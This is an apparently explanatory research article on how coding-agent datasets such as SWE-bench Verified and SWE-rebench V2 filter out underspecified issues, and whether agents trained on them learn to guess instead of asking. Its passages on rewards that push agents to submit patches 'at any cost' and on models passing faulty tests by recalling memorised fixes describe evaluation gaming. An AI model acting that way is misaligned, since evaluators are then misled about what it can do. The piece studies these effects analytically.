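# Removing underspecified software issues from coding datasets, and whether agents then guess instead of asking

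## What an underspecified issue is, and when asking pays

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to open and edit a software project's files and run commands. Researchers test such agents, and increasingly train them, on past issues from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. An issue is a report that may describe a bug or request a feature. People write issues in ordinary prose, some more carefully than others.

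An issue is underspecified when it lacks information that an expert would need to produce the intended fix. A developer who receives one can ask the person who wrote it. The people who assemble datasets for coding agents often remove such issues instead, since failure on a task that nobody could solve from its text reveals little about the agent. Removing them makes sense for evaluation but may be less suitable for training, because an agent that works only on clear issues has no chance to learn that it should sometimes ask. It might then pick one interpretation of a vague request and build that.

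### How a task works

Most of these datasets follow the pattern that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues set out in *SWE-bench* (2023). They began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, which check whether the code behaves as it should. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

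The agent gets the issue text and a snapshot of the code from before the fix. The text averages 195 words and the code 438,000 lines, so much of the work lies in finding the right place. The agent searches, edits, runs things to see what happens, and submits. It never sees the original fix or the tests, which is why people call them hidden tests. A grading program then runs two groups of them on the edited code:

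- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. They check that the problem is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the agent has broken nothing else, and the median task has 51 of them.

An agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

This works well when the issue is clear. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) contains a clear issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which a user reports that a function crashes on a particular input and includes the three lines that trigger the crash. The hidden test calls the function on that same input and checks the result, so anyone who repairs the function passes.

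### Three faults that look alike

Several things can go wrong between an issue and its tests, and people use the word "underspecified" for all of them.

The plainest fault in an issue is missing information. For example, suppose a user complains that dates "come out wrong" in an exported file but gives no example or expected format. Even a skilled programmer couldn't tell from the complaint which format the user wanted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecificity as missing information that would prevent an expert from creating a successful solution. An expert would also read the rest of the project, which supplies much of what an issue leaves out. Reviewers for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later benchmark, had to separate ambiguity that nearby code and the project's conventions resolve from true underspecification,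 where nothing available to the agent settles the question.

An issue can also be ambiguous, meaning that it supports two or more reasonable readings. OpenAI gives the example of a report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one method accepts a parameter called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing anything. It was unclear whether this was a bug or intended. A developer could reasonably make the method obey the parameter or delete the parameter. The maintainers instead left the parameter in place and added a warning that it was deprecated.

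The hidden test for that task passes only if the warning has exactly the maintainers' wording, which they settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see. This is a fault in the tests, and it can occur even when the issue is clear. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a task from Django, a web framework, where the issue asks that a date field stop crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test accepts only the string "0-0-0" as the result. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. By Aggarwal and Hu's criterion, tests are overspecified if they would fail some of the correct fixes written by competent developers who know the project and have read the issue, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

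The distinction matters because asking helps when an issue is ambiguous or missing information, but mostly doesn't help when the tests are overspecified. The person who reported the Django crash presumably has no opinion about "0-0-0". In another SymPy task, from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the issue covers one bug while the tests cover three, because the original developer fixed all three in one pull request. The person who reported the one bug may well not know about the other two. Only someone who had read the tests could give a useful answer, so an agent's failure on such a task isn't evidence that it guessed when it should have asked.

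It isn't always clear whether an issue is underspecified or its tests are too broad, though. When tests check something the text doesn't mention, one can blame either, and OpenAI has done both. In its February 2026 post, it called tests that check functionality missing from the description "wide" tests. In the later audit, it renamed that category "underspecified prompts". A count of underspecified tasks therefore means little without knowing which definition was used.

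OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests for one another, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A dataset keeps the opening message and the final code but drops the conversation in between, which helps explain why so many issues are underspecified. For some of them, people did discuss the details, but the task leaves that discussion out. Mining old issues can't be the whole explanation, though. *TestJack* (2026) counts about a quarter of the tasks in DeepSWE as having underspecified prompts, although DeepSWE's creators wrote and reviewed those prompts themselves.

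### What a curator can do with an unclear issue

A curator who finds an unclear issue can drop it, add the missing details, or keep it and supply someone who answers questions.

The simplest approach is a clarity filter, which removes tasks whose issue text seems too vague. OpenAI had people judge the issues when it made SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects tasks at a much larger scale, uses a language model instead. The model has to imagine an experienced engineer who must resolve the issue without asking anyone questions. Under that condition, an issue that a single question would clear up is as bad as a hopelessly vague one.

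Adding details makes an underspecified task usable. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), people added a list of requirements to the problem statements, along with the names and signatures of the functions that the tests call. These details help with overspecified tests too, since they steer the agent towards the solutions that those tests accept. They also answer questions that the agent might otherwise have asked.

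Supplying someone who can answer the agent's questions is the most work. In the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a language model plays the user. It sees the full issue, while the agent sees only a vague summary. The model answers from the full issue, and if a detail isn't there, it says it doesn't have that information. The researchers made their vague issues by shortening clear ones, because naturally vague issues come without the verified complete version that the simulated user needs to answer questions.

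A curator can also do nothing, and leave the unclear issue in the set with nobody to ask. The original SWE-bench is like that.

### When a question is worth its cost

Even with a helpful user at hand, an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the chance of success if the agent guesses, *q* the chance once it has an answer, and *c* the cost of the question, on a scale where a successful fix is worth 1. Guessing is worth *p* and asking is worth *q* − *c*, so asking pays when

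*q* − *p* > *c*.

This is an example of a rule from decision theory, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) state for language-model agents in general in *Value of Information*. An agent should ask only if the expected value of its best action after hearing the answer exceeds that of its best action now by more than the penalty for asking.

Suppose an issue has two equally likely readings, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it knows which is right. If it guesses, it picks the right reading half the time, so *p* = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it asks and gets an answer, *q* = 0.8. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, asking scores 0.7 and guessing scores 0.4. On a clear issue, *p* and *q* are both 0.8, so asking lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.7 and interrupts someone needlessly.

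The penalty here is 0.3 for a missed question (not asking about an underspecified issue) and 0.1 for a needless question (asking about a fully specified one). Researchers measure both a missed-question rate and a needless-question rate. An agent can bring the first to zero by always asking, and the second to zero by never asking.

Ambiguity alone doesn't justify a question. If one reading is 90% likely, *p* rises to 0.72, the answer adds only 0.08, and the agent should go ahead without asking. It should also go ahead when both readings lead to the same code. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark built on planning problems, a solver computes how much each missing fact can change the best decision, and that amount determines whether a question about the fact was worth asking. Higher stakes make asking more worthwhile. If a successful fix is worth 10 instead of 1, an answer adds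 0.8 in the 90% case, well above the 0.1 penalty for a question.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, note that users can correct an agent after it has acted, which weakens the case for asking. In the earlier example with two equally likely readings, suppose that the user immediately notices and corrects a wrong reading, at a penalty of *d*. An agent that acts first has the same 0.8 chance of success as one that asks, and incurs the penalty only half the time. Acting first is therefore better whenever *d* is below 0.2, twice the penalty for asking a question. So guessing isn't always a mistake, provided that somebody checks the agent's work and correcting it takes little effort. If the user needs an afternoon to discover a wrong reading, asking first is better.

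If no user can answer, *q* equals *p*, so asking yields *p* − *c*, which is always less than the *p* from not asking.

### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. With a test-based reward, the score depends only on whether the hidden tests pass. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing version, where every test must pass, a standard recipe for software engineering agents.

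Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give the details of one such system. An attempt earns 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for attempts that run on too long. The agent makes ten attempts at each task, and the procedure compares each attempt with the average of its group:

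advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

If four attempts out of ten pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8, ignoring the deduction for length and a small constant in the denominator. If all ten get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Put an unclear issue into this machinery with nobody to ask. If no attempt hits on the intended reading, the task has no effect. If a few do, training reinforces those few. An agent that stopped to point out that the issue was unclear would get 0, the same as for a wrong fix, so any guess with some chance of success is at least as good as stopping. Keeping unclear issues without an answerer would therefore reward guessing. (In fairness, it would also reward guessing well, which includes reading the surrounding code for hints about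 what the maintainers prefer. That is a real skill.)

In their discussion, Golubev and colleagues judge that a reward of this type encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when success is unlikely. They don't measure this, but it is interesting because they had already filtered out the unclear issues, and because the tools they list for the agent (shell commands, an editor, search, a submit command) include no way to ask anyone a question.

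So "no unclear issues in training" and "nobody to ask in training" are different causes, and a training set can have either without the other. With the numbers from the example, and the cost of 0.1 for a question whether or not an answer comes, the four combinations look like this:

| | Somebody answers | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear issues | ask 0.7, don't ask 0.8 | ask 0.7, don't ask 0.8 |
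| Unclear issues | ask 0.7, guess 0.4 | ask 0.3, guess 0.4 |

Asking is better than not asking only when the issue is unclear and somebody answers. If a curator removed the clarity filters and changed nothing else, the dataset would move from the top right of the table to the bottom right, where asking is still worse because nobody answers. A dataset made up entirely of unclear issues, with someone who answers every question, would also be flawed, because an agent could do well on it by asking every time.

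### The claims to test

The suspicion that cleaned datasets make agents guess is really a chain of claims, and each can fail separately:

1. Curators filter unclear issues out of the sets on which developers train agents, as well as the ones on which they test them.
2. Training on the filtered sets never rewards a question.
3. Agents trained in this way carry the habit into real work, and pick an interpretation even when a person is there to answer.
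4. The filtering causes this habit, as opposed to the missing answerer or something outside the datasets, such as the instructions that a company gives its deployed agent.
5. Training on unclear issues with somebody who answers would make agents ask when they should, without making them ask about everything.

The first claim needs care because SWE-bench Verified is a test set, and testing an agent doesn't change it. However, a developer who chooses between models by their scores will favour whichever does best without asking. The fourth claim is the hardest to establish. If agents rarely ask, filtering and never having had anyone to ask would explain it equally well. Separating the two explanations requires comparing agents that differ in only one respect. The four cells of the table are a reasonable outline of the experiment, which would train copies of one model under each condition, then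 count the questions they ask on clear and unclear issues with a user present.

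## SWE-bench Verified: how annotators removed unclear issues

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 professional software developers review SWE-bench and mark the tasks that would be unfair to test a model on. It then published 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which it made to test models rather than train them. The review is still relevant to whether agents guess, because its instructions define a good coding task and because *SWE-rebench V2* later used the developers' labels to check its own automatic filter.

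### Why OpenAI cleaned the benchmark

OpenAI wanted the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking whether its models are becoming dangerous. The framework tracked autonomy, among other risks, and software tasks were a key part of judging whether a model had reached "Medium" autonomy risk. Every model fails impossible tasks, so including them lowers scores and makes a capable model look safer than it is. OpenAI found three sources of such failures in SWE-bench: overly specific tests, underspecified issues, and software environments so hard to set up reliably that tests could fail whatever the agent did.

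Given that purpose, it's reasonable that nobody answers the agent's questions, since a person filling in the gaps would make it harder to measure what the model can do alone. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason, though, and SWE-bench had never included anyone for the agent to ask.

### What the developers had to judge

OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and would-be annotators had to pass a test based on those 50. The annotators didn't need to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they got time to read the code. Three annotators labelled each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per annotator.

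The form they filled in is public, as OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. Annotators read the issue text and nothing else about the request: they had to ignore external links and the discussion below the issue, since the agent gets neither. Then they had to imagine being an experienced engineer with full access to the code who must resolve the issue, but who is "not able to ask for clarification". On that assumption they rated the text from 0 to 3:

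- 0: It is clear what a successful solution requires.
- 1: There are some blanks to fill in, but there is a sensible interpretation.
- 2: The issue is vague, and it is unclear what a successful solution would look like.
- 3: It is almost impossible to understand the request without further information.

OpenAI treated 0 and 1 as minor and 2 and 3 as severe enough to discard the task.

The condition about clarification rules out even an issue that one short answer would settle. *SWE-rebench V2* later set the same condition for its language model. In the notation of the previous section, the annotators estimated *p*, the chance of success without an answer, but did not consider *q*, the chance with one. Asking is worthwhile when *q* is well above *p*, which happens mostly on tasks where *p* is low, and the form removes those tasks. On the remaining tasks, an agent that never asks should do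 about as well as one that asks wisely. OpenAI need not have intended this, because it follows from defining a good task as one that an engineer can do without asking questions.

Issues rated 1 have small gaps but stay in the benchmark because one interpretation is clearly sensible. The agent should fill in the gaps and carry on, which is also good behaviour in ordinary work if the interpretation really is obvious. The annotators may have been poorly placed to judge how obvious it was, because the form told them to get familiar with the original pull request before rating the issue. Someone who has just looked at the fix may find the request clearer than someone who hasn't.

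Annotators rated the tests on a second 0-to-3 scale. A 0 meant that the tests would accept every correct solution, a 1 that they might reject some unusual ones, a 2 that they might reject reasonable solutions, and a 3 that they were too narrow or too broad, or checked something other than what the issue was about. OpenAI warned annotators about the most common problem, which is a test that relies on a function name, variable name or error message that the original developer invented and the issue never mentions.

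Annotators also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, they could assume that someone had already clarified what was wanted and that the engineer only had to work out how to do it. No other part of the form allows for clarification. Annotators had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters, so some explanations presumably name the missing fact, but the form has no question about what the engineer would have asked or whether the person who wrote the issue could have answered.

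### The highest of three labels

OpenAI combined the three reviews by taking the most severe label on each scale. It then dropped every task with a 2 or a 3 on either scale, and any task that an annotator had flagged for another major problem, so a single annotator could get a task removed.

Suppose that each annotator wrongly objects to 15% of the clear issues and rightly objects to 70% of the unclear ones, and that they err independently. (These numbers are invented.) A clear issue then survives only if all three annotators accept it, which happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Here is how the rule compares with the alternatives:

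| Rule | Clear issues dropped | Unclear issues dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 15% | 70% |
| Two of three must object | 6% | 78% |
| Any one of three can object | 39% | 97% |

The rule is good at catching unclear issues, but it also discards more of the clear ones. OpenAI chose it because it is easy to miss a problem by accident, and acknowledged that the filtering was "likely to be overzealous". This tradeoff is reasonable for a test set if the aim is confidence in the tasks that remain.

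The filter removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks. Annotators flagged 38.3% for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and they flagged many tasks for both. The often-repeated claim that over a third of SWE-bench issues are underspecified counts every issue that at least one of three developers considered underspecified.

A later project gives a clue to how often the three annotators disagreed. To get reliable labels for an automatic assessor of such tasks, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), from a group at Zhejiang University, kept only tasks on which all the annotators agreed, then cleaned those by hand. That left 1,076 tasks for clarity and 833 for tests. The annotators had flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 issues as unclear, or about 651, so all three agreed that the other 1,048 or so were clear. If "agreed" means that all three fell on the same side of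 the line between 1 and 2, then all three found at most about 28 issues unclear, plus however many the cleaning removed. Unless it removed hundreds, most of the 651 flagged issues had at least one developer who thought the text was good enough to work from.

This inference is rough and would change if the group required identical ratings. But it suggests that, for many of the discarded issues, some engineers would ask for clarification and others would just start. An agent would need practice on such issues to learn when to ask.

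*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the benchmark to seven other programming languages and followed the same annotation guidelines, but combined labels differently. Two annotators rated each task, then reviewed each other's ratings and agreed on one. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, about 66%, compared with about 32% for OpenAI's filter. The projects and the earlier screening steps also differed, so how the labels were combined can't explain the whole gap, but annotators who have to defend an objection to a colleague will sometimes drop it.

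### How much the clarity scale removed by itself

Suspect tests were enough to rule out 61.1% of the tasks, and all the criteria together ruled out 68.3%. So at most 7.2% of the tasks, or about 122, were removed for an unclear issue without also having suspect tests. If OpenAI had dropped only the clarity scale, the benchmark would have gained at most that many candidates.

At least four in five of the issues that annotators flagged as underspecified also had tests that they flagged as unfair. One would expect this, because when an issue allows two readings, the original developer picked one and wrote tests for it, and those tests reject reasonable solutions based on the other. A curator who only insists on fair tests will therefore remove most of the unclear issues too, without reading their text. Anyone who wants to keep the ambiguous tasks would have to relax the clarity rule and also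 supply the clarification that makes the tests fair.

Annotators also removed many clearly written issues whose tests were unfair. They removed 68.3% of tasks in total. The text had been flagged as unclear in 38.3% of tasks, and the other 30% were removed even though nobody had flagged their text. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives an example from Django, in which the issue asks the maintainers to deprecate the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`. The request is clear, but the test checks the exact wording of the deprecation warning, so an agent that did what the issue asked but worded the warning differently would fail.

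After filtering, about 539 tasks remained. OpenAI cut these to 500 by keeping as many as it could of the tasks that would take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random from the shorter ones.

### The scikit-learn task in detail

In its annotation instructions, OpenAI used the scikit-learn issue about the ignored `copy` parameter as its example of a bad task, with a score of 2 for clarity and 3 for tests.

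The issue concerns `TfidfVectorizer`, a class that turns documents into tables of weighted word counts. The hidden test creates a vectorizer, fits it to a few toy documents, and calls its `transform` method with `copy=True`. It then checks for a deprecation warning with a particular text, which states that the parameter is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22, and that backward compatibility will end in version 0.24.

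So an agent with only the issue text must decide to deprecate the parameter, choose the same removal version as the maintainers, and word the warning as they did, which it has almost no chance of doing.

Asking the user who filed the report wouldn't have helped the agent, because he didn't know the answer. A maintainer could have told the agent to deprecate the parameter, and the agent would then have written a change that any colleague would accept. That change would still have failed unless the maintainer also dictated the sentence. OpenAI was right to remove this task from a test set. It is also a poor example of a task to keep for agents to practise asking, because a useful answer wouldn't have earned the reward.

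The filtering raised scores, as intended. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, resolved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, using the best open-source agent program OpenAI tried. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly those that take less than an hour, as should happen if a filter removes impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

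Those scores are now out of date, but the benchmark still measures the same kind of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe it as a somewhat biased subset of real coding, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions. They add that the filter drops issues that an engineer might have solved with more context. They cite an analysis by Amazon in which 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests. A bug report usually describes reproducible wrong behaviour, whereas a feature request leaves more to decide and so gives an agent more reason to ask questions.

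### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. Another team then checked any problems they flagged.

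They found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these 138 tasks, which OpenAI judged made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked functionality that the description never mentions. Those shares are 49 and 26 tasks, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two of the OpenAI staff involved. Another 5.1% had other faults.

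One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that these diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that record what kind of value a variable holds, and he gave an example of the output he wanted. The developer who fixed this happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. If an agent gives the same function another name, the import fails, the test file doesn't load, and the agent scores nothing even if its diagrams are correct.

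The example of a wide test is the SymPy task from the previous section, where the issue describes one bug but the tests cover three. The function, `nthroot_mod`, solves equations in modular arithmetic, and according to the issue it misses one root in a special case. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed this bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Such tasks got past a filter that had removed two thirds of the candidates, even though the form explicitly warned annotators about invented function names. The highest-label rule helps only if at least one of the three annotators notices the problem, and some faults are hard for anyone to notice. In the Latent Space interview, Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's evaluations team, explained that a fault is much easier to find when you can compare the tests with a very smart agent's best attempt than when you consider the task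 in the abstract. The annotators of 2024 had no such attempts. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI who worked on the original campaign, thought that perhaps it should have used more than three reviews.

The filter discarded some clear issues because one of the three annotators had doubts, and it kept some unfair tests that all three had missed.

### Why the error rates differ so much

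In 2025 Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's 59.4% covers only 138 of those tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tasks are naturally more common in such a group, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Brand and Denain also started from failures, the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid (35%). At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. If tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved are invalid at the same rate, the total comes to 10%. They meant this as an upper bound and judged strictly, counting one task as invalid because its issue mentions negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes.

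| | Brand and Denain | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people examined | 40 of the 85 that five top submissions all failed | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve |
| Faulty among those | 14 (35%) | 82 (59.4%) |
| Share of all 500 tasks | 5–10%, by extrapolation | at least 16.4% |

As shares of the whole benchmark, the two estimates are closer, at roughly 10% and 16%. OpenAI's 16% is a minimum, because its engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks, some of which may have faults that o3 got around. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks they audited. The remaining gap probably reflects the larger number of reviewers and their different standards, and Brand and Denain acknowledge that judgements vary with how much one expects an engineer to know about a project's conventions. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed" and still cites the estimate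 of 5 to 10%.

### Passing tests that nobody could pass

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had resolved 93.9% of the tasks, averaged over five trials. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Even if Claude Mythos Preview solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the faulty ones.

One explanation is that models remember the original fixes. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 and decided to implement it. OpenAI then tested its own models and those of Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce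 the original fix, or word-for-word details of the issue, for at least some tasks.

The test set had therefore leaked into training. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, and models learn from the code, issues and release notes of such projects as text. Rewarding an agent for solving these 500 filtered tasks with nobody to ask would matter more for the claim about guessing, but OpenAI's probes give no evidence that anyone did that.

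Memorisation may not fully explain how models pass the faulty tasks. Anthropic had a model compare each submitted change with the original fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised it, then rescored its models without the suspicious tasks. At its reference setting, which removes between 8 and 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't account for the improvement, while acknowledging signs of it in all three benchmarks. This result concerns the gap between two models, so it doesn't show how either passes the faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may be more solvable than the reviewers thought. A model that has learned a project's conventions could also guess a name or default that its maintainers would choose.

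Whether a model remembers the maintainers' choice or guesses it makes little difference to the question of whether agents ask, because either way the model gets credit for supplying a detail the issue left out. Glaese said in the Latent Space interview that, at the level scores had reached, the benchmark had started to measure how well an agent guesses the name of a specific function. Some of those guesses will be wrong in a company's private code, which the model has not seen before.

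OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* instead, though its own later audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. When the Latent Space host asked what an ideal coding benchmark would measure, Watkins suggested using slightly underspecified tasks to see whether the model makes reasonable design decisions. Such a benchmark would bring back some of the unclear issues that annotators removed in 2024, but it would grade how well the agent decides on its own, and an agent that stopped to ask would still need someone to answer.

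## SWE-rebench and other training sets: automated filters for clarity

SWE-bench Verified is a test set, so its clarity filter affects what agents learn only if someone applies a similar filter to training tasks. Nebius, a cloud-computing company in Amsterdam, has done this in two large collections of tasks it released, SWE-rebench and SWE-rebench V2. Its researchers used OpenAI's annotations to build or check the clarity ratings in both.

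Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain in *SWE-rebench* that if an issue leaves out something essential, or the tests reject correct fixes, a good attempt fails and reinforcement learning penalises the agent for a fault in the task. OpenAI was concerned that faulty tasks make models look weaker than they are. Removing those tasks addresses both problems, but the first SWE-rebench collection had more than 21,000 tasks, too many for people to read. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, a Huawei paper on automatic labelling, estimate that having people label 1,000 tasks costs around $100,000.

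### How SWE-rebench V2 selects its tasks

The second collection is the one that drops unclear issues. *SWE-rebench V2* begins with 29.5 million pull requests from GitHub and narrows them down in stages:

1. Keep pull requests that change tests and link to an issue (805,598).
2. Drop projects with few stars or few closed issues (583,809 remain).
3. Have an agent work out how to install each project, run the tests before and after the original fix, and keep tasks where at least one test goes from failing to passing (41,349).
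4. Drop tasks with unclear issues (33,049).
5. Run the tests three times and drop tasks whose results vary (32,079).

The fourth stage removes 8,300 tasks, or 20% of those that reach it. This is an upper limit on the number removed for unclear issues, because the stage also removes tasks that may contain sensitive information. The third stage removes far more tasks, mostly for reasons unrelated to how the issue is written.

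Three language models, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judge how clear each issue is. Each model gets a prompt adapted from OpenAI's annotation form, which keeps the ban on asking for clarification and includes an example issue for each score from 0 to 3. An issue stays only if all three models rate it clear enough to work from.

### What a single judge catches

The researchers tested their judges on the 1,699 SWE-bench issues that OpenAI's developers had rated. They counted an issue as underspecified if any of its three annotators had given it a 2 or a 3, which makes 38.3% of the issues underspecified. For the prompt they chose, they report a precision of 0.83 (the share of issues flagged as underspecified that were underspecified), a recall of 0.10 (the share of underspecified issues that the judge flagged) and an accuracy of 0.65 (the share of all verdicts that were right).

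These numbers would mean very different things depending on whether a "positive" is a clear issue or an underspecified one, but the accuracy settles it. Suppose it means underspecified. There are about 651 such issues, and the judge finds 10% of them, or 65. For a precision of 0.83 it must flag about 78 issues in total, so 13 of its flags are wrong:

| | People flagged it | People accepted it |
|---|---|---|
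| Judge flags it | 65 | 13 |
| Judge accepts it | 586 | 1,035 |

The judge then classifies 1,100 of the 1,699 issues correctly, which matches the reported accuracy of 0.65. If "positive" meant clear, the accuracy would be 0.43. So a single judge finds only about one in ten of the issues that people flagged. People had flagged 36% of the 1,621 issues it accepts, barely less than the 38.3% before filtering.

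Other prompts had higher recall. The same model found 24% of the underspecified issues with OpenAI's form alone, at a precision of 0.75, and 40% with a version that GPT-5.2 had expanded with extra advice, at a precision of 0.66. The researchers chose the prompt with the lowest recall because they cared most about precision, presumably since every wrong flag throws away a task they had already worked to make runnable.

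The chosen prompt differs from the plain form only in that the judge also sees the original fix and the tests. Recall fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with that addition. This drop would be expected if a request looks clearer to someone who already knows the answer, as may have happened to OpenAI's annotators.

### What three judges catch

The pipeline rejects an issue if any one of its three judges flags it, so its recall for underspecified issues can't be lower than that of its best judge. But the paper reports a recall of only 0.06 for a "consensus" of the three judges, compared with 0.22 for a single judge with the same prompt. The "consensus" figure must therefore be for a rule that flags an issue only when all three judges do. The paper doesn't report the recall of the rule the pipeline uses.

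With the plain form of the prompt, the three judges individually find 24%, 18% and 10% of the underspecified issues. Together they find between 24%, if the weaker two only find issues that the strongest also finds, and 52%, if they never overlap. About a quarter of the issues that survive would be ones that a person had flagged in the best case, and about a third in the worst case. The chosen prompt probably does worse, because it cut the strongest judge's recall by more than half.

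The stage removed 20%, which is more than these figures suggest. With the chosen prompt, the tested judge flagged 78 of 1,699 issues, or 4.6%, so three judges at that rate could remove at most 14%. The other two judges may flag more, or the removal of sensitive data may account for part of the difference. V2's issues may also be vaguer than SWE-bench's, since they come from thousands of projects rather than 12 popular ones.

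SWE-rebench V2 treats its filtered tasks as still imperfect and uses a model to attach diagnostic labels to each one. The "ambiguous spec" label marks issues that lack the expected behaviour, steps to reproduce the problem, or acceptance criteria. The paper suggests dropping labelled tasks early in training and bringing some back later. It also suggests using tasks that point to outside web pages to train agents that can browse. It doesn't suggest pairing ambiguous tasks with someone who can answer the agent's questions.

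### How far people agree on what is unclear

The recall of 0.10 is very low, but it was measured against unreliable labels, because OpenAI's three annotators often disagreed. After some cleaning, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found only 61 issues that all three considered underspecified, so they disagreed on about nine in ten of the 651 flagged issues.

The judge flagged 78 issues, which is close to those 61. If they are mostly the same ones, the judge is reasonably good at spotting issues that everyone finds unclear, and its "misses" are cases where two out of three developers would have agreed with it. The published figures don't show whether the two groups overlap.

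Oliva and colleagues found this agreement hard to get. Seven software engineering researchers applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks, with two people rating each task. The work took about 882 hours over seven weeks, and they met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They wanted at least 0.67, but alpha for clarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. They report the figure for OpenAI's annotators as 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another.

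The split issues matter more for guessing than the 61 that everyone rejects. Most of the split issues appear to survive the V2 filter, so an agent trained on V2 may see many unclear issues. It has nobody to ask about them, so a test-based reward reinforces its lucky guesses. Low agreement would also make it harder to train an agent to ask at the right moments, because the labels for when it should have asked would depend heavily on which engineer supplied them.

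Some of the ratings are wrong by OpenAI's own rules. In an issue from matplotlib, a plotting library, a user asks what two parameters in a piece of code do. The code appears only in a linked picture that the agent can't open, though a user could clarify the question by pasting one line. The annotators still rated the issue clear.

### Attempts at better labels

After trying to label issues by hand, the Huawei group built SPICE, an automatic labeller. To make a checklist, the group took 20 issues on which OpenAI's annotators had agreed and collected the reasons that recurred in their written explanations, such as missing context, vague language and no way to reproduce the problem. A language model applies the checklist to an issue's title and text three times, and SPICE takes the majority rating. Rating the clarity of 1,000 issues costs about 11 cents.

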